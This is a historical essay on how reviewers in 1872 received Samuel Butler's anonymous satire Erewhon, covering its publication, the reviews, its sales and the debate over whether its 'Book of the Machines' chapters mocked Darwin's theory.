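# How Samuel Butler's Erewhon and Its Machine Chapters Were Received in 1872

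## The book that reviewers received in March 1872

*Erewhon* is a satirical novel by the English writer Samuel Butler (1835–1902). Trübner of London published it anonymously in the last days of March 1872. Its narrator crosses a mountain range and finds an unknown country, Erewhon, whose name is "nowhere" with the letters rearranged. The people there destroyed most of their machines centuries ago, after a scholar persuaded them that machines were evolving and would eventually rule mankind. Butler devotes whole chapters to the scholar's treatise, The Book of the Machines, and to another writer's reply. The novel sold quickly. Some reviewers read the machine chapters as mockery of Charles Darwin, whose *On the Origin of Species* had come out in 1859, and by June Butler was writing a new preface to correct them.

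Butler was a clergyman's son. In a letter to Darwin of 1 October 1865, now in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), he explained that he had wanted to study art as soon as he found he "could not conscientiously take orders". His father objected, so he went to New Zealand, farmed sheep there for five years, sold up, and came back to London to paint. He had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* in the colony and, he wrote, it "thoroughly fascinated" him, though he knew no natural history. In December 1862 he published a dialogue defending the theory in *The Press*, the Christchurch newspaper. A copy reached Darwin, who thought its account of his theory so clear that he tried to interest an English editor in reprinting it. The author of the machine chapters was therefore familiar with natural selection and not hostile to it, but reviewers had no way of knowing this because the book was anonymous.

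### The story and its text

The narrator is a young man of twenty-two on a sheep station in a colony he refuses to name. Jones (1919), in *Samuel Butler, Author of Erewhon*, counts these opening pages among Butler's autobiographical passages. A native guide, Chowbok, accompanies the narrator part of the way towards the mountains, then runs off. The narrator crosses the range alone, and the Erewhonians arrest him. They find a watch on him, which displeases them very much, and he spends some months in prison learning the language.

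Once out, he discovers that Erewhonians punish people for being ill and treat crime as an illness. A man is tried for having consumption, while an embezzler receives sympathetic visits from his friends and treatment from a sort of moral physician. Respectable people keep accounts at the Musical Banks, handsome buildings that have music and issue their own coinage. Everyone professes deep respect for this money, but no one can buy anything with it. The banks represent churches, as most English readers probably recognized. The narrator lodges with a family, falls in love with the daughter, Arowhena, and finally escapes with her by balloon.

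Most people now read *Erewhon* in a revised text that no reviewer saw in 1872. In a preface dated 7 August 1901, included in the Project Gutenberg version, *Erewhon; Or, Over the Range*, Butler explains that he had gone through the whole book for "literary inelegancies" and added about sixty pages, mainly to secure a new term of copyright. That was a large addition, since the first edition had 246 pages, according to Author Wars, an online bibliography. Butler hoped that only the best critics would notice where the new material joined the old. He had also worked on revisions earlier. St John's College, Cambridge, owns a copy of the fifth edition of 1873 into which he pasted two manuscript pages that later went into the text.

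A sentence or chapter number in a modern copy may therefore not match the first edition. One chapter certainly contains later thinking, because in it an Erewhonian philosopher outlines a theory that Butler said he first put forward in *Life and Habit* in 1877.

The evidence is stronger for the machine chapters, whose argument in the revised edition is very probably the one reviewers read, even if some of the wording differs. Butler had rewritten and enlarged that part twice before it reached what he called its first-edition form. In 1901 he was still fairly satisfied with the parts he had "repeatedly rewritten" and wanted to cut the pages he had written only once. He also recalled that before 1870 he had already written about the machines, the Musical Banks, the trial for consumption and the world of the unborn, so the main targets of the satire were all there from the start.

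### The Book of the Machines

Butler never says in his own voice what he thinks of the treatise, which the reader sees only in the narrator's abridged translation. An antiquary, curious about the watch, gives the narrator a reprint of the work, which had caused a revolution some five hundred years earlier. The narrator leaves out whatever he finds too obscure, and later has to throw the original away to save his life.

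The scholar argues that anyone who saw the earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust would have thought it impossible for anything conscious to come out of it. Consciousness came anyway, so nobody is entitled to assume that it has now taken its last form. The scholar suggests that the more advanced machines might be the beginning of a new form.

Machines show little consciousness at present, but this does not reassure him, because a mollusc does not have much either. He is alarmed by how much faster machines are advancing than animals and plants. Supposing that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, he points to how far machines have come in the last thousand, and the world may last another twenty million. He insists that no existing machine frightens him, but he thinks the machines of his day are to those of the future as the early saurians are to man. Machines may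 well get smaller as they improve, as clocks did when they developed into watches. He wants to stop them while people still can.

The scholar playfully asks where consciousness begins. He describes a plant that closes on a fly but ignores a raindrop, and a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall to the window. If this is not consciousness, he asks, what is? The potato leads him to the best argument in the treatise. Perhaps actions that people dismiss as mechanical involve some consciousness, in which case the higher machines already have the germs of it. Or perhaps they involve none, in which case, if evolution is true, conscious man descends from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from today's machines in the same way. A believer in evolution will have trouble rejecting both possibilities. But the argument shows only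 that conscious machines are not impossible, and the scholar continues as though he had proved more.

He does see one gap, which is that plants and animals reproduce and machines apparently do not. He answers that a reproductive system is just a system for reproduction, and that machines make most other machines. People set them to do it, but red clover also needs the humble bee to reproduce, and no one concludes that it has no reproductive system. People may play the same role for the steam engine, which he calls the vapour-engine, as the bee does for the clover.

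The scholar anticipates the objection that a machine for making thimbles is not itself a thimble. He replies that a butterfly does not produce a butterfly either, but lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis. No engine has ever built another whole engine, but he thinks it a mistake to regard an engine as one creature. He compares it to a city, with each part bred by its own specialised breeders. The narrator mentions that he left untranslated a long section in which the scholar sorts machines into genera and species and finds rudimentary organs in them. The antiquary adds his own example, the little knob under the bowl of the narrator's tobacco pipe, which he declares must once have been a broad flat base for standing the pipe on a table.

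An obvious objection to the comparison with the bee is that people can decide to stop making machines, and much of the treatise deals with this. The common view is that man is the master, since he scraps any machine that fails to serve him. The scholar answers that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master." He argues that if people lost every machine, down to the knife and the rag of clothing, along with all knowledge of how to make them, mankind would be extinct in six weeks.

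The scholar also argues that no one can safely neglect machines, because anyone who does will lose to his competitors. Machines cannot fight one another for survival as animals do, so people do it for them by building the good ones and scrapping the bad. Stokers, colliers, coal merchants and sailors spend their lives feeding engines, and more people may already be tending machinery than tending people. He emphasizes that a steam engine eats its own coal, while a spade is powered by the food the digger eats.

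The scholar last answers the objection that the driver has a will, since he can stop the train whenever he likes and the engine cannot. He replies that the driver only likes to stop where his employers have told him to or where something is on the line. The driver obeys his employers because they keep him in food and warmth, just as coal and water keep the engine running. The scholar concludes that a man does what his constitution and circumstances make him do, and that if this seems doubtful, it is only because nobody knows all the circumstances.

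Some Erewhonians were willing to accept all this. They argued that machines would look after people as people look after cattle and dogs, that the change would be too gradual to hurt anyone's pride, and that most people would put up with any arrangement that gave them better food and clothes for less money. The scholar has no argument against them. He says that he shrinks with horror from the idea that anything could surpass his race, just as he would from believing that his remotest ancestors were not human. If he believed that of even one of them, he would "lose all self-respect". Yet he has been reasoning from evolution for many pages. Butler leaves readers free to take this as mockery of people who rejected Darwin out of wounded dignity, or as a sign that the whole treatise is solemn nonsense.

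The scholar asks his country to halt mechanical progress and destroy every improvement of the past three hundred years. He would have preferred to go back five hundred years but is willing to compromise.

### The reply, and the mangle

Only one writer made a serious attempt to answer him, arguing that machines are limbs rather than creatures. Other animals keep their limbs attached to their bodies, while man, a "machinate mammal", leaves his lying about and picks them up when he wants them. A spade lengthens the forearm, an umbrella is an organ for keeping off rain, and a train is a seven-leagued foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, the human body is now evolving through machines.

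In the reply to the treatise, the writer's one real fear is that machines will make life so easy that weak people survive and pass on their weakness, until the body is only a leftover. He also argues that if machines are limbs, a man who can order a special train is a more highly developed organism than a man who has to walk, and the respect of the poor for the rich is a natural feeling, like a dog's for its master. Butler is plainly joking here, so the reply is no more reliable than the treatise as a guide to his own opinion.

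The Erewhonians decided that the first writer had the better argument. They then argued for several years over a type of mangle popular with washerwomen and ruled that it was dangerous. They settled on destroying everything invented in the previous 271 years, a period just long enough to include the mangle. Civil war between machinists and anti-machinists is said to have killed half the population, and the anti-machinists won it with the help of several newly invented weapons.

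### From newspaper articles to a novel

Both positions came from Butler's journalism. "Darwin among the Machines" appeared in *The Press* on 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius". Cellarius describes machines as a new kingdom of life and man's likely successors, and ends by calling for war to the death against them. In London, Butler rewrote and enlarged the piece as "The Mechanical Creation", which was published on 1 July 1865 in *The Reasoner*, a small paper run by the secularist G. J. Holyoake. He rewrote it again as the scholar's treatise.

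The reply has a separate source. In 1901 Butler recalled a second article in *The Press*, from "a different point of view", which he had used for five pages of the revised edition. He had no copy and thought it had appeared shortly after the first. Henry Festing Jones, his friend and biographer, identifies it in the introduction to Butler's *Erewhon, or Over the Range* (1923) as "Lucubratio Ebria", Latin for something like "drunken night thoughts". It appeared on 29 July 1865, two years later than Butler remembered. Jones matches it to the last four pages of the machine chapters in his edition, where the second author calls machines limbs.

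In July 1865 Butler published two articles, four weeks apart and on opposite sides of the world. One treated machines as rival creatures, the other as parts of the human body. In the second he also corrected an earlier correspondent of the paper, who was in fact Butler himself, for regarding machines as living things.

This was a habit of Butler's. He told Darwin in the letter of 1865 that he had "assumed another character" to carry on the quarrel over his first dialogue, and Darwin replied that he had enjoyed the part where Butler criticised himself. Butler had argued both cases while concealing his identity, apparently with equal pleasure, so it is risky to treat either Erewhonian as his spokesman.

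For some years after that, Butler wrote hardly anything and tried to succeed as a painter. In the autumn of 1870 a friend, F. N. Broome, suggested that he string his old articles together into a book. Butler worked on it only on Sundays. He took the manuscript to the publishers Chapman & Hall on 1 May 1871, because he had seen an advertisement for *The Coming Race*, Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel about an underground people, and it sounded uncomfortably similar to his own book. By his account, he had finished everything by then except the last twenty pages and a few stray sentences. The machine chapters were therefore complete almost a year before anyone reviewed them.

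Chapman & Hall refused the book after their reader called it a philosophical work with little chance of popularity. Butler said in 1901 that he would probably have given the same advice. He described the reader only as a man who had since reached "the highest rank among living writers". That fits the novelist George Meredith, who read manuscripts for the firm, and biographers usually identify him as the reader.

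Butler was abroad when he heard, and he set the manuscript aside for six or seven months, part of which he spent in a remote area of Italy. Early in 1872 he offered it to Trübner. The usual account is that Trübner took no financial risk and Butler paid for publication with money lent by Henry Hoare, a banker he knew.

On 29 March 1872 Butler wrote to his friend Eliza Savage that her copy was ready to collect. According to Jones's introduction, he had inscribed it as the first copy and thanked her for her "many invaluable suggestions" and corrections. The public got the book within a day or two. The Smithsonian's catalogue record of *Erewhon, or, Over the range* describes a volume bound in brick-red cloth and printed by Ballantyne and Company. In a one-sentence preface, the only guidance he offered, Butler asked readers to pronounce Erewhon as three short syllables.

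## The reviews, the sales and the naming of the author, April to July 1872

Early in April 1872, a few days after *Erewhon* went on sale, Butler told Miss Savage that he could see his way "to getting some reviews", though it was still a little soon. Jones prints the letter but does not identify the people Butler meant to approach. At least eight notices followed in the British press, most of them by mid-May.

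### What the reviewers thought of the book

The earliest known notice appeared on 12 April in the *Pall Mall Gazette*, a London evening paper. *The Course of Butler's Literary Fame* (Whimster, 1953) quotes a passage in which the reviewer says that the whole scope of English law is changing. He suggests that anyone who reads the book philosophically will probably conclude that imprisoning a man for catching typhus is as reasonable as sending a murderess to hospital. Either a reformer or someone who thought the courts too soft on murderers could have written this in earnest.

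The same paper printed more about the book four weeks later. The British Newspaper Archive's *'Erewhon' Boy* reproduces parts of a review dated 10 May, including a passage from the novel about the Erewhonian stock exchange. This is probably a second notice rather than a misdated copy of the first, because Butler dated the first 12 April in his *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901 and again in *"Erewhon" and the "Spectator"* (Butler, 1902), a letter to the editor. In the letter he called the April piece an "article". It may have been a comment on the law, with the novel as an illustration, in which case the paper had not yet properly reviewed the book.

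*The New Gulliver* filled four columns of The Spectator on 20 April. A reviewer in The Spectator (1902) recalled that it had run as a subleader, meaning that the editors put it among their own opinion articles. The anonymous writer began by declaring that nothing of *Erewhon*'s kind since Swift had been abler, or more bitter and contemptuous. He was a believer who admired the author's skill and thought his doctrine poisonous, and he kept the two judgements separate throughout.

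He argued that Swift had attacked human vices, whereas this author wanted people to blush for what they think and feel "in their highest moods". He guessed that the author was a "universal sceptic" who thought it absurd to hold people more responsible for their morals than for their health, to believe that any real being lays down what is right, or to speculate much about what existing things might turn into. In his reading, this left only the advice to take one's ideas of right from the society around one. As evidence he cited the narrator's praise for the "high Ydgrunites", who conform unless they have a good reason not to. They are the better followers of the goddess Ydgrun, whose name is an anagram of Grundy, after Mrs Grundy, the proverbial guardian of respectability.

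He still liked much of the book. He enjoyed the mountain crossing and thought the author had worked out the exchange of illness and crime "very skilfully". He granted that the idea had some force, because people do punish as crimes what are really moral illnesses caught from bad parents and surroundings. He found the irony about the ladies who go wistfully to the Musical Banks among the most telling in the book. He thought the machine chapters were among the cleverest parts and the Colleges of Unreason, which stand for the universities, were the poorest.

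The reviewer gave reasons where he disagreed. He pointed out that a people who regarded disease as crime ought to worship Strength and Beauty, whereas the Erewhonians worship Hope and Justice. The narrator tells Arowhena that justice would be just as admirable if no goddess of justice existed. The reviewer suggested she might have answered that children learn to respect justice from a just father, and that they lose something when he disappears or they stop trusting him. He also noticed that the narrator, seeing a nearly empty bank, reflects that most people know where to find what does them good. He fairly asked whether the author would accept full churches as evidence on the other side.

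The reviewer ended by warning that anyone who accepted the book's teaching would find himself morally and intellectually "nowhere". Butler still counted the review as favourable. He was surely right about its effect on sales, since it called the book both the cleverest satire since Swift and a danger to religion, and each description gave readers a reason to buy it.

The *Saturday Review* carried a cooler notice, probably in the second half of April to judge by its page numbers. According to Whimster, the reviewer thought the satire "somewhat commonplace and easy" and the allegory too far-fetched and complicated to be brilliant, although he conceded that the book contained many ingenious remarks. The *Examiner* of 27 April was much warmer. Its reviewer liked exactly what had offended the *Spectator*'s reviewer. He hoped that the book would shake the "dry bones" of moral and religious formulas,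 and expected it to reach people who would be repelled by anything like a sermon. *Vanity Fair* on 4 May and the *Scotsman* on 17 May drew attention to the satire, and the *Echo*, in a notice Whimster does not date, found the book clever, striking and original.

At least one foreign magazine reviewed *Erewhon* within months of its publication. The German journal *Die Grenzboten* ran "Ein neuer Capitän Gulliver" ("A New Captain Gulliver") in its second volume for 1872, and the reviewer said the novel had just come out in London. He ranked some of its chapters with the best English humour in Swift's manner and thought the judge's speech at the trial for consumption was the funniest thing one could read, but he found the satire on baptism flat. He suspected that the author really wanted criminals to be treated like patients, though he allowed that the author might be laughing at critics who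 credited him with intentions he never had.

The German reviewer then tried to explain why people should hate murderers but pity consumptives if both are equally victims of causes outside their control. This was the book's central paradox, and no one at the *Spectator* addressed it so directly. His first answer was that the murderer is dangerous and the consumptive harms only himself. He saw that this was not enough, because if consumption were as catching as the plague (it is infectious, though few doctors then believed so), people would still pity the patient more than they hated him. His second answer was that disapproval is worth having where it works. It can restrain someone inclined to murder but cannot cure a lung, so hating the sick would waste healthy hatred. He added that this holds whatever one believes about free will, a subject he thought had baffled the author.

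### How much the surviving notices prove

Whimster took six of the British notices from R. F. Rattray's *Samuel Butler: a Chronicle and an Introduction* (1935): those in the *Echo*, the *Pall Mall Gazette* of 12 April, the *Spectator*, *Vanity Fair*, the *Scotsman* and the *Examiner*. She observes that all six are favourable but does not explain how Rattray chose them. The one notice she cites independently of him, in the *Saturday Review*, is lukewarm, which is a reason to suspect that his selection favoured praise. Rattray might have used the extracts that publishers print in advertisements, which the *Echo*'s compliment would suit, or cuttings that Butler kept because he liked them, but this is a guess. Because nobody knows how the six were selected, they are a poor measure of critical opinion.

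Butler's own account is better evidence. In his *Preface to Second Edition*, dated 9 June 1872, he thanked his critics for their "leniency and consideration". He also complained there about those who had misunderstood him, so his thanks were not simply politeness. The reception was probably kind on the whole, with more exceptions than Rattray's selection suggests.

Whimster's account includes no review from the *Athenaeum*, the quarterlies or any newspaper in New Zealand or Australia, though some of them may have reviewed the book. Reviews from New Zealand would be particularly interesting, since settlers in Canterbury might have recognised both the landscape and the author. Jones quotes a note in which Butler admits that the book's route to the pass follows the real geography of the upper Rangitata, except that he used one gorge twice.

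### How fast the book sold

In 1901 Butler recalled that the first edition had sold out in about three weeks. Evidently nobody had expected to need a second edition, because he had not taken moulds (casts of the set type from which a printer could make plates for later printings). The printer had to set the whole book again.

Three weeks after publication was about 20 April, the day the *Spectator* review appeared. If Butler remembered correctly, that review, one of the two he credited with the book's success, can have led to hardly any sales of the first edition.

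Butler's letters of 1872 suggest a slower sale. On 11 May he told Darwin that he had decided to leave any explanation of the machine chapters to a second edition, "if a second edition was called for". He was describing what he had thought before publication, so this does not prove that copies were still unsold, but he would probably have mentioned it if his first novel had sold out three weeks earlier. On 30 May he wrote that the second edition was "now in preparation" and that he had already dealt with the machines in its preface (*From Samuel Butler 30 May 1872*, Darwin Correspondence Project). The project's editors, citing Peter Raby's 1990 biography, state that the first printing had sold out by the end of May and that the new one came out in July.

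The two accounts do not strictly conflict, because a book that sold out in April had also sold out by the end of May. But Butler also remembered that the printer reset the type immediately, and since the new edition appeared in July, May fits better. He may have been counting his three weeks from the first review, which would put the sellout at 3 May. The size of the edition is unknown. Butler called it "unusually large" in June but gave no number, and for an unknown writer paying his own costs that could mean several hundred copies or a couple of thousand.

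Butler made few changes for the second edition and announced that he would never revise the book again. He then made some very slight changes before the printer took moulds that summer for the plates, which were used for every later printing until 1901. The book had reached a fifth edition by 1873, when a Dutch translation appeared. A German translation followed in 1879.

Whimster reports that in November 1899 Butler drew up a table to analyse the sales of his books, all of which he had published at his own expense. *Erewhon* was the only one that had made a profit, and his accumulated loss on the books came to £960 17s. 6d.

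### The Coming Race

By June people were already attributing the success of *Erewhon* to Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race*, and were doing so "very generally", as Butler wrote in the second preface. He disliked this explanation. He called it a natural mistake and answered with the dates of his own manuscript, adding that he had deliberately not looked at Bulwer-Lytton's book until he had returned his last proofs. He then read it with pleasure and was surprised by the number of small resemblances.

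The dates show that Butler was not an imitator, but they do not explain why people bought his book, which was the question he was supposed to be answering. A reader who had enjoyed one anonymous satire about an unknown people in 1871 might well have bought another in 1872, regardless of when it was written.

Stories about imagined societies and futures were in fashion. In June 1871 a writer in *The Spectator* had listed several recent examples, including a forecast in *Blackwood's* of England's conquest by the Germans and a story in *Fraser's* about an empire of materialists in the year 2071. He thought *The Coming Race* the most elaborate of them and compared it with Swift, a compliment his paper gave *Erewhon* ten months later. The two books were still being paired the following year. In the *Examiner* of 26 April 1873, a reviewer of Edward Maitland's *By and By*, a novel set some centuries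 in the future, feared "too many imitations of 'Erewhon' and 'The Coming Race'" (reprinted by *Science Fiction Studies* in *Documents in the History of Science Fiction*).

*The Coming Race* therefore very likely helped to create an audience for *Erewhon*. It is impossible to measure how much it helped, and it cannot explain why reviewers praised the writing.

### Anonymity, and the announcement of 25 May

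Butler later gave much of the credit for the book's success to its anonymity, in a note of 1887 that he revised in 1898 and Jones printed. Reviewers, he wrote, could not rule out that the author was "a somebody" whom it would be unwise to attack and profitable to praise. His uncle Philip Worsley was fond of telling him the same thing, and Butler agreed, though he disliked him. In 1901 Butler put the two early reviews first and added a gentler version of the theory, which he credited to a friend, that *Erewhon* had had the charm of "an unknown voice".

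Jones thinks it quite likely that reviewers had Bulwer-Lytton in mind, since rumours that he wrote *The Coming Race* must have been going round well before he died in January 1873. Perhaps so, but the reviews show little sign that their writers were afraid of offending a great man. The *Spectator* accused the unknown author of wanting to destroy belief in God, and the *Saturday Review* called his satire easy.

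Mystery about the author was not enough to sell a book by Butler. He published his next one, *The Fair Haven* (1873), as the work of an invented author, edited by the author's invented brother. It was an ironic defence of the resurrection, and it sold poorly. The different subject may explain the poor sales, but they are still evidence against the theory that *Erewhon* sold mainly because its author was unknown.

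The *Athenaeum* identified Butler as the author of *Erewhon* on 25 May. Jones supposes that Butler allowed the announcement because he had told so many friends that secrecy was pointless. Butler had already signed his own name to a letter he sent Darwin about the book two weeks earlier. According to Jones, "the demand fell 90 per cent" as soon as the *Athenaeum* revealed that the author was "a nobody".

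The evidence for that figure is weak. Jones gives no source for it, and he did not become Butler's friend until 1876, so at best he was probably repeating something Butler told him. It is also unclear what anyone could have measured, because the first edition had sold out by about the time of the announcement and the second did not reach the shops until July. Booksellers' orders might have dropped sharply, but orders often do after a first rush, with or without an announcement. Three further editions by the end of 1873 also seem surprising after a fall of nine-tenths, though each may have been small.

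All the dated British notices also appeared before 25 May, so there are no later reviews by people who knew Butler's name to compare them with. Interest probably did fade, but we can't tell how much of that was due to his being named.

### Friends, family and dinners

Butler's friends read the book before most of the critics did. Miss Savage sent him a letter that mixed sarcasm with praise, and he enjoyed both. A Mr Heatherley told him that it did not drag. Another friend, Giles, finished it and immediately started again. Butler most valued the approval of a man called Gogin, because Gogin "would not stand being bored". But he wrote that he never quite trusted anything his friends said unless they were scolding him.

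Charles Pauli, a close friend from Butler's New Zealand days, was frightened because he expected Butler's father to disinherit his son. Pauli had already persuaded Butler to remove the trial of a young man whose offence was letting his guardian have a valuable property too cheaply, because Butler's family would have recognised one of their own transactions in it. Butler restored the passage in 1901.

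On 28 May, three days after the *Athenaeum* named him, Butler wrote to his parents at Langar so that they would not learn the news from some other paper. He confessed at length and told them how well the book was doing, which he later admitted to Miss Savage "was injudicious". Jones quotes no reply. He invites readers to imagine one from *The Way of All Flesh*, Butler's autobiographical novel, and then writes it himself, with a father who hopes the success will not last and a mother who is wounded but cheerful. This invented reply is not evidence of what Butler's parents wrote. Butler and his father quarrelled bitterly that autumn, but over land in Shrewsbury.

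Strangers also wrote to Butler. One anonymous correspondent, a clergyman to judge by the handwriting, told him he had misquoted the Latin grammar and should have written *agricolas* instead of *agricolae*. Butler corrected the mistake in the second edition and explained in the preface that it was due to a mix of ignorance, design and a slip of the pen.

Success also brought Butler invitations, but he was bad at being a celebrity. Two friends, the banker Henry Hoare and W. T. Marriott, urged him to model his style on that of the Liberal critic John Morley. Butler got Morley's book on Voltaire and disliked it very much. Marriott then gave a splendid dinner and seated the two writers together in the middle of the table, where the other guests expected brilliant conversation. Butler could later remember nothing either of them had said, only that he had disliked and distrusted Morley. They met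 at Marriott's again a year or two later and got on no better. By then, Butler recalled, people thought they had overrated *Erewhon*, and he did not altogether disagree.

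## What reviewers made of the machine chapters

The long review in The Spectator of 20 April is the only British notice from 1872 known to discuss the machine chapters. It is also the only one whose full text is easy to find. Modern accounts quote only a few sentences from the others, and none of these extracts mentions machines. This is weak evidence that the reviewers ignored the subject, since they may have discussed it in passages that were not quoted.

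The extracts give some idea of what caught the reviewers' attention. The longer ones in Whimster are about law, morals and religion, and the one that The British Newspaper Archive reproduces is about the stock exchange. The *Saturday Review* complained of a complicated allegory, by which its critic might have meant the machines, the Musical Banks or the whole book. His notice ran on to a second page, so he had room to discuss the machines. Whimster quotes one phrase from the *Echo* and nothing from *Vanity Fair* or the *Scotsman*. In Germany, the reviewer for *Die Grenzboten* worked hardest on the puzzle of illness and crime.

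Illness and crime may well have interested reviewers more than machines did, but this is based on a count of fragmentary evidence. When discussing the book's success, Atmore (2014) calls the machine chapters "particularly sensational" in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, but the known reviews do not support this.

### The *Spectator*'s summary

The *Spectator*'s reviewer gave the machines a little over 400 words, about a seventh of his article, and roughly a third of that is quoted from the novel. He gave more space to illness and crime, and also to the Musical Banks. Still, his coverage of the machines was roughly in proportion to their share of the book. In the 1923 *Erewhon*, which reprints the revised text, the three machine chapters fill 31 of some 240 pages. The proportion was probably a little higher in the shorter first edition.

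The reviewer's summary is lively but not very exact. He says a learned Erewhonian argued that machinery was improving much faster than man and would probably become self-sustaining "in the course of a few centuries", leaving man in second place. The scholar in the novel thinks in millions of years. The reviewer also left out the treatise's opening discussion of consciousness, its reference near the end to man's non-human ancestors, and the reply, in which a second writer treats machines as limbs.

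He did quote the clover and the bee at length, and he thought the passage "happily rebutted" the objection that machines cannot reproduce. Oddly, he never mentions Darwin, although the example comes from *On the Origin of Species*. Darwin explained there that only humble-bees visit red clover, so cats may help the clover by eating the mice that destroy the bees' nests. Butler's scholar even repeats that only the humble-bee can help the clover reproduce. The reviewer either missed the borrowing or thought it too obvious to point out. Someone who knew *Erewhon* only from his article would have had little reason to connect the machines with evolution.

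### What the *Spectator* thought they meant

The reviewer called this part of the novel "skilful beyond measure", stronger praise than he gave the skill of any other part, but admitted in the same sentence that its drift was "hardly so clear" as that of the rest. He then said what its general intention "evidently" was, but gave several answers.

The reviewer thought, first, that the author wanted to discredit confidence in long trains of reasoning. This fits the treatise well, since the scholar's small and fairly plausible steps lead to a country where owning a watch is an offence. This reading is also the part of the review closest to what Butler told Darwin three weeks later.

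The reviewer added that the author was warning against great scholastic institutions, which may lead a nation into "the most absurd and ruinous conservatism". This reading has less support in the novel. The reviewer may have taken the idea from the Colleges of Unreason, which come just before the machine chapters, but it was one man's book that persuaded the Erewhonians, and they acted on it through revolution and civil war. They became conservative only afterwards, by keeping the ban on machines for centuries.

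He cared most about his religious explanation. He thought the author believed that half the moral creeds of nations were arbitrary inheritances from "some powerful but prejudiced mind". He called The Book of the Machines "a sort of intellectual Bible of falsehood" and said the author wanted to show it dominating Erewhon as the real Bible dominates England. He had no doubt that the author thought the real Bible just as false, and more dangerous.

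The Erewhonian ban on machines does somewhat resemble a religious taboo. The officials who find the narrator's watch react at once with displeasure, without arguing about the future of machinery. But the treatise is an odd sort of scripture, because the scholar who wrote it reasons with his readers and answers their objections, and another writer was free to publish a reply. The narrator also gets his copy from an antiquary, which suggests that the book no longer governs everyone's life.

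The reviewer had also decided that *Erewhon* as a whole was an attack on belief in God. The machine chapters were the largest part that did not obviously attack religion, and he probably interpreted them to fit that view. In his letter of 1902, Butler disputed other parts of the review but did not address the remarks on machines, including the comparison with the Bible.

At the start of the article, however, the reviewer had supposed that the author found it absurd, among other things, to speculate too much about "the possible developments of what is already in existence". He must have meant the machine chapters, since nothing else he discusses fits that description. On this account the Erewhonians thought too boldly, which is a different fault from the tame obedience of a nation under a false Bible. People who argued themselves into a ban and then kept it out of habit could have both faults,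 but the reviewer never connected the two ideas.

### The suspicion that the author was laughing at Darwin

No known review of 1872 states that the machine chapters ridicule Darwin, and none comes closer than that remark about "possible developments". The evidence that reviewers read the chapters this way comes from Butler himself. In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he told Darwin he was sorry that "some of the critics" had thought he was laughing at the theory. Four weeks later, in the *Preface to Second Edition*, he regretted that reviewers had "in some cases been inclined" to treat the chapters as an attempt to reduce the theory to an absurdity. He didn't name a newspaper in either text.

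Butler was probably telling the truth. He might have exaggerated in the letter, since the critics gave him a reason to write to a famous man. But in the preface he was addressing the reviewers in public, and he would have looked foolish complaining about something none of them had printed. Still, his wording is mild. A reviewer "inclined" to a view could have given it only half a sentence, and "some cases" may mean only two.

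Butler wrote his letter on 11 May, so the *Scotsman*'s review of 17 May cannot have prompted it. Unless he had in mind papers missing from the modern lists, that leaves the *Pall Mall Gazette*, the *Saturday Review*, the *Examiner*, *Vanity Fair* and possibly the *Echo*, whose notice has no known date. The *Pall Mall Gazette*'s second notice came out the day before he wrote and may have provoked him, but this is only a guess from the timing. The *Spectator* is a less likely possibility, if Butler took its phrase about "possible developments" as a reference to Darwin.

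### Why the chapters made readers think of Darwin

The critics' suspicion was reasonable, whoever they were. Butler had started from Darwin in 1863 with *Darwin Among the Machines*, which described the lever, the wedge and the pulley as among the "earliest primordial types of mechanical life". Darwin had used the word "primordial" for the form from which all living things might have descended.

Even without that article, reviewers in 1872 could read about a scholar who sorts engines into species, finds rudimentary organs in them and describes how people preserve the good ones and scrap the bad. Even the Erewhonians who look forward to life under the machines assume that machines "will war eternally" among themselves. The scholar fears that man may become an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". This image also has a source in Darwin, who reported in the *Origin* that he had tickled aphids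 with a hair to imitate the ants that feed on their secretions. Darwin was also in the news, having applied his theory to human beings a year earlier in *The Descent of Man*.

A reader can turn all this into an argument against Darwin only by adding a step that the scholar never takes. Darwin used variation, selection and useless leftover organs to argue that species descend from one another. Engines and watches seem to show the same things. If such evidence proves descent in animals, it ought also to prove that engines are a living race on their way to replacing mankind. The reader must then add that this conclusion is ridiculous, so the evidence cannot be worth much in animals either.

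A Darwinian has a good answer to this. Animals inherit their variations from their parents, while an engineer designs an engine's shape. The bee helps the clover to reproduce but does not design the next flower. On this view the theory is sound, but the scholar has misapplied it and is the target of the satire. The machine chapters do not settle which interpretation is right.

The passage about the narrator's tobacco pipe can be read as serious or satirical about equally well. The antiquary compares the useless little knob under the pipe's bowl to a rudimentary organ, and he sounds like a parody of a naturalist. Darwin had made a similar comparison in earnest, likening rudimentary organs to letters that stay in the spelling of a word after people have stopped pronouncing them. A reader who remembered this could take the pipe as a neat illustration of Darwin's point, while anyone else would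 probably have thought Butler was making fun of it.

The anti-Darwinian reading has lasted. Atmore argued against a version of it in 2014, judging *Erewhon* "less critical of Darwin than is commonly supposed". Butler's later attacks on Darwin in print give modern readers a reason for this reading that nobody had in 1872. Atmore points out that Butler broke with Darwin at least ten years after writing the first machine articles.

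Atmore thinks one of Butler's targets was Darwin's conflation of natural selection with artificial selection, in which a breeder deliberately chooses which animals to keep. Machines would be a good way to expose the confusion, since people always do the choosing. If Atmore is right, the critics Butler complained about had noticed a real criticism of Darwin but exaggerated it. But Butler hinted at no such criticism when he wrote to Darwin, and professed to believe the theory "most firmly".

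Atmore also sees a religious target in the machine chapters. Natural theologians, most famously William Paley, argued that apparent purpose in nature implies a conscious designer, just as a watch implies a watchmaker. Butler's scholar reasons similarly when he credits a potato with consciousness because it grows towards the light. Atmore takes this as a reduction to absurdity of any argument from purposeful behaviour to conscious intention. This reading is closer to that of the *Spectator*'s reviewer than to that of the critics who suspected an attack on Darwin, although the reviewer was thinking of the Bible and not of Paley.

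### Whether anyone took the danger seriously

The *Spectator*'s reviewer never asked whether machines might really overtake people. In all his explanations he assumed that the Erewhonians were wrong to fear it, calling their policy absurd and their great book false. The question does not come up in the extracts from the other papers, but these are too short to show that their writers ignored it.

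The critics who thought the author was laughing at Darwin cannot have been alarmed either. A reduction to absurdity works only if everyone agrees that the conclusion is absurd, so these critics must also have thought the idea of machines ruling people was nonsense. Butler agreed with them on that point, calling the theory "obviously absurd" in his letter to Darwin. The novel also gave readers little reason to worry, with comic details such as a nation's years of argument over a washerwoman's mangle.

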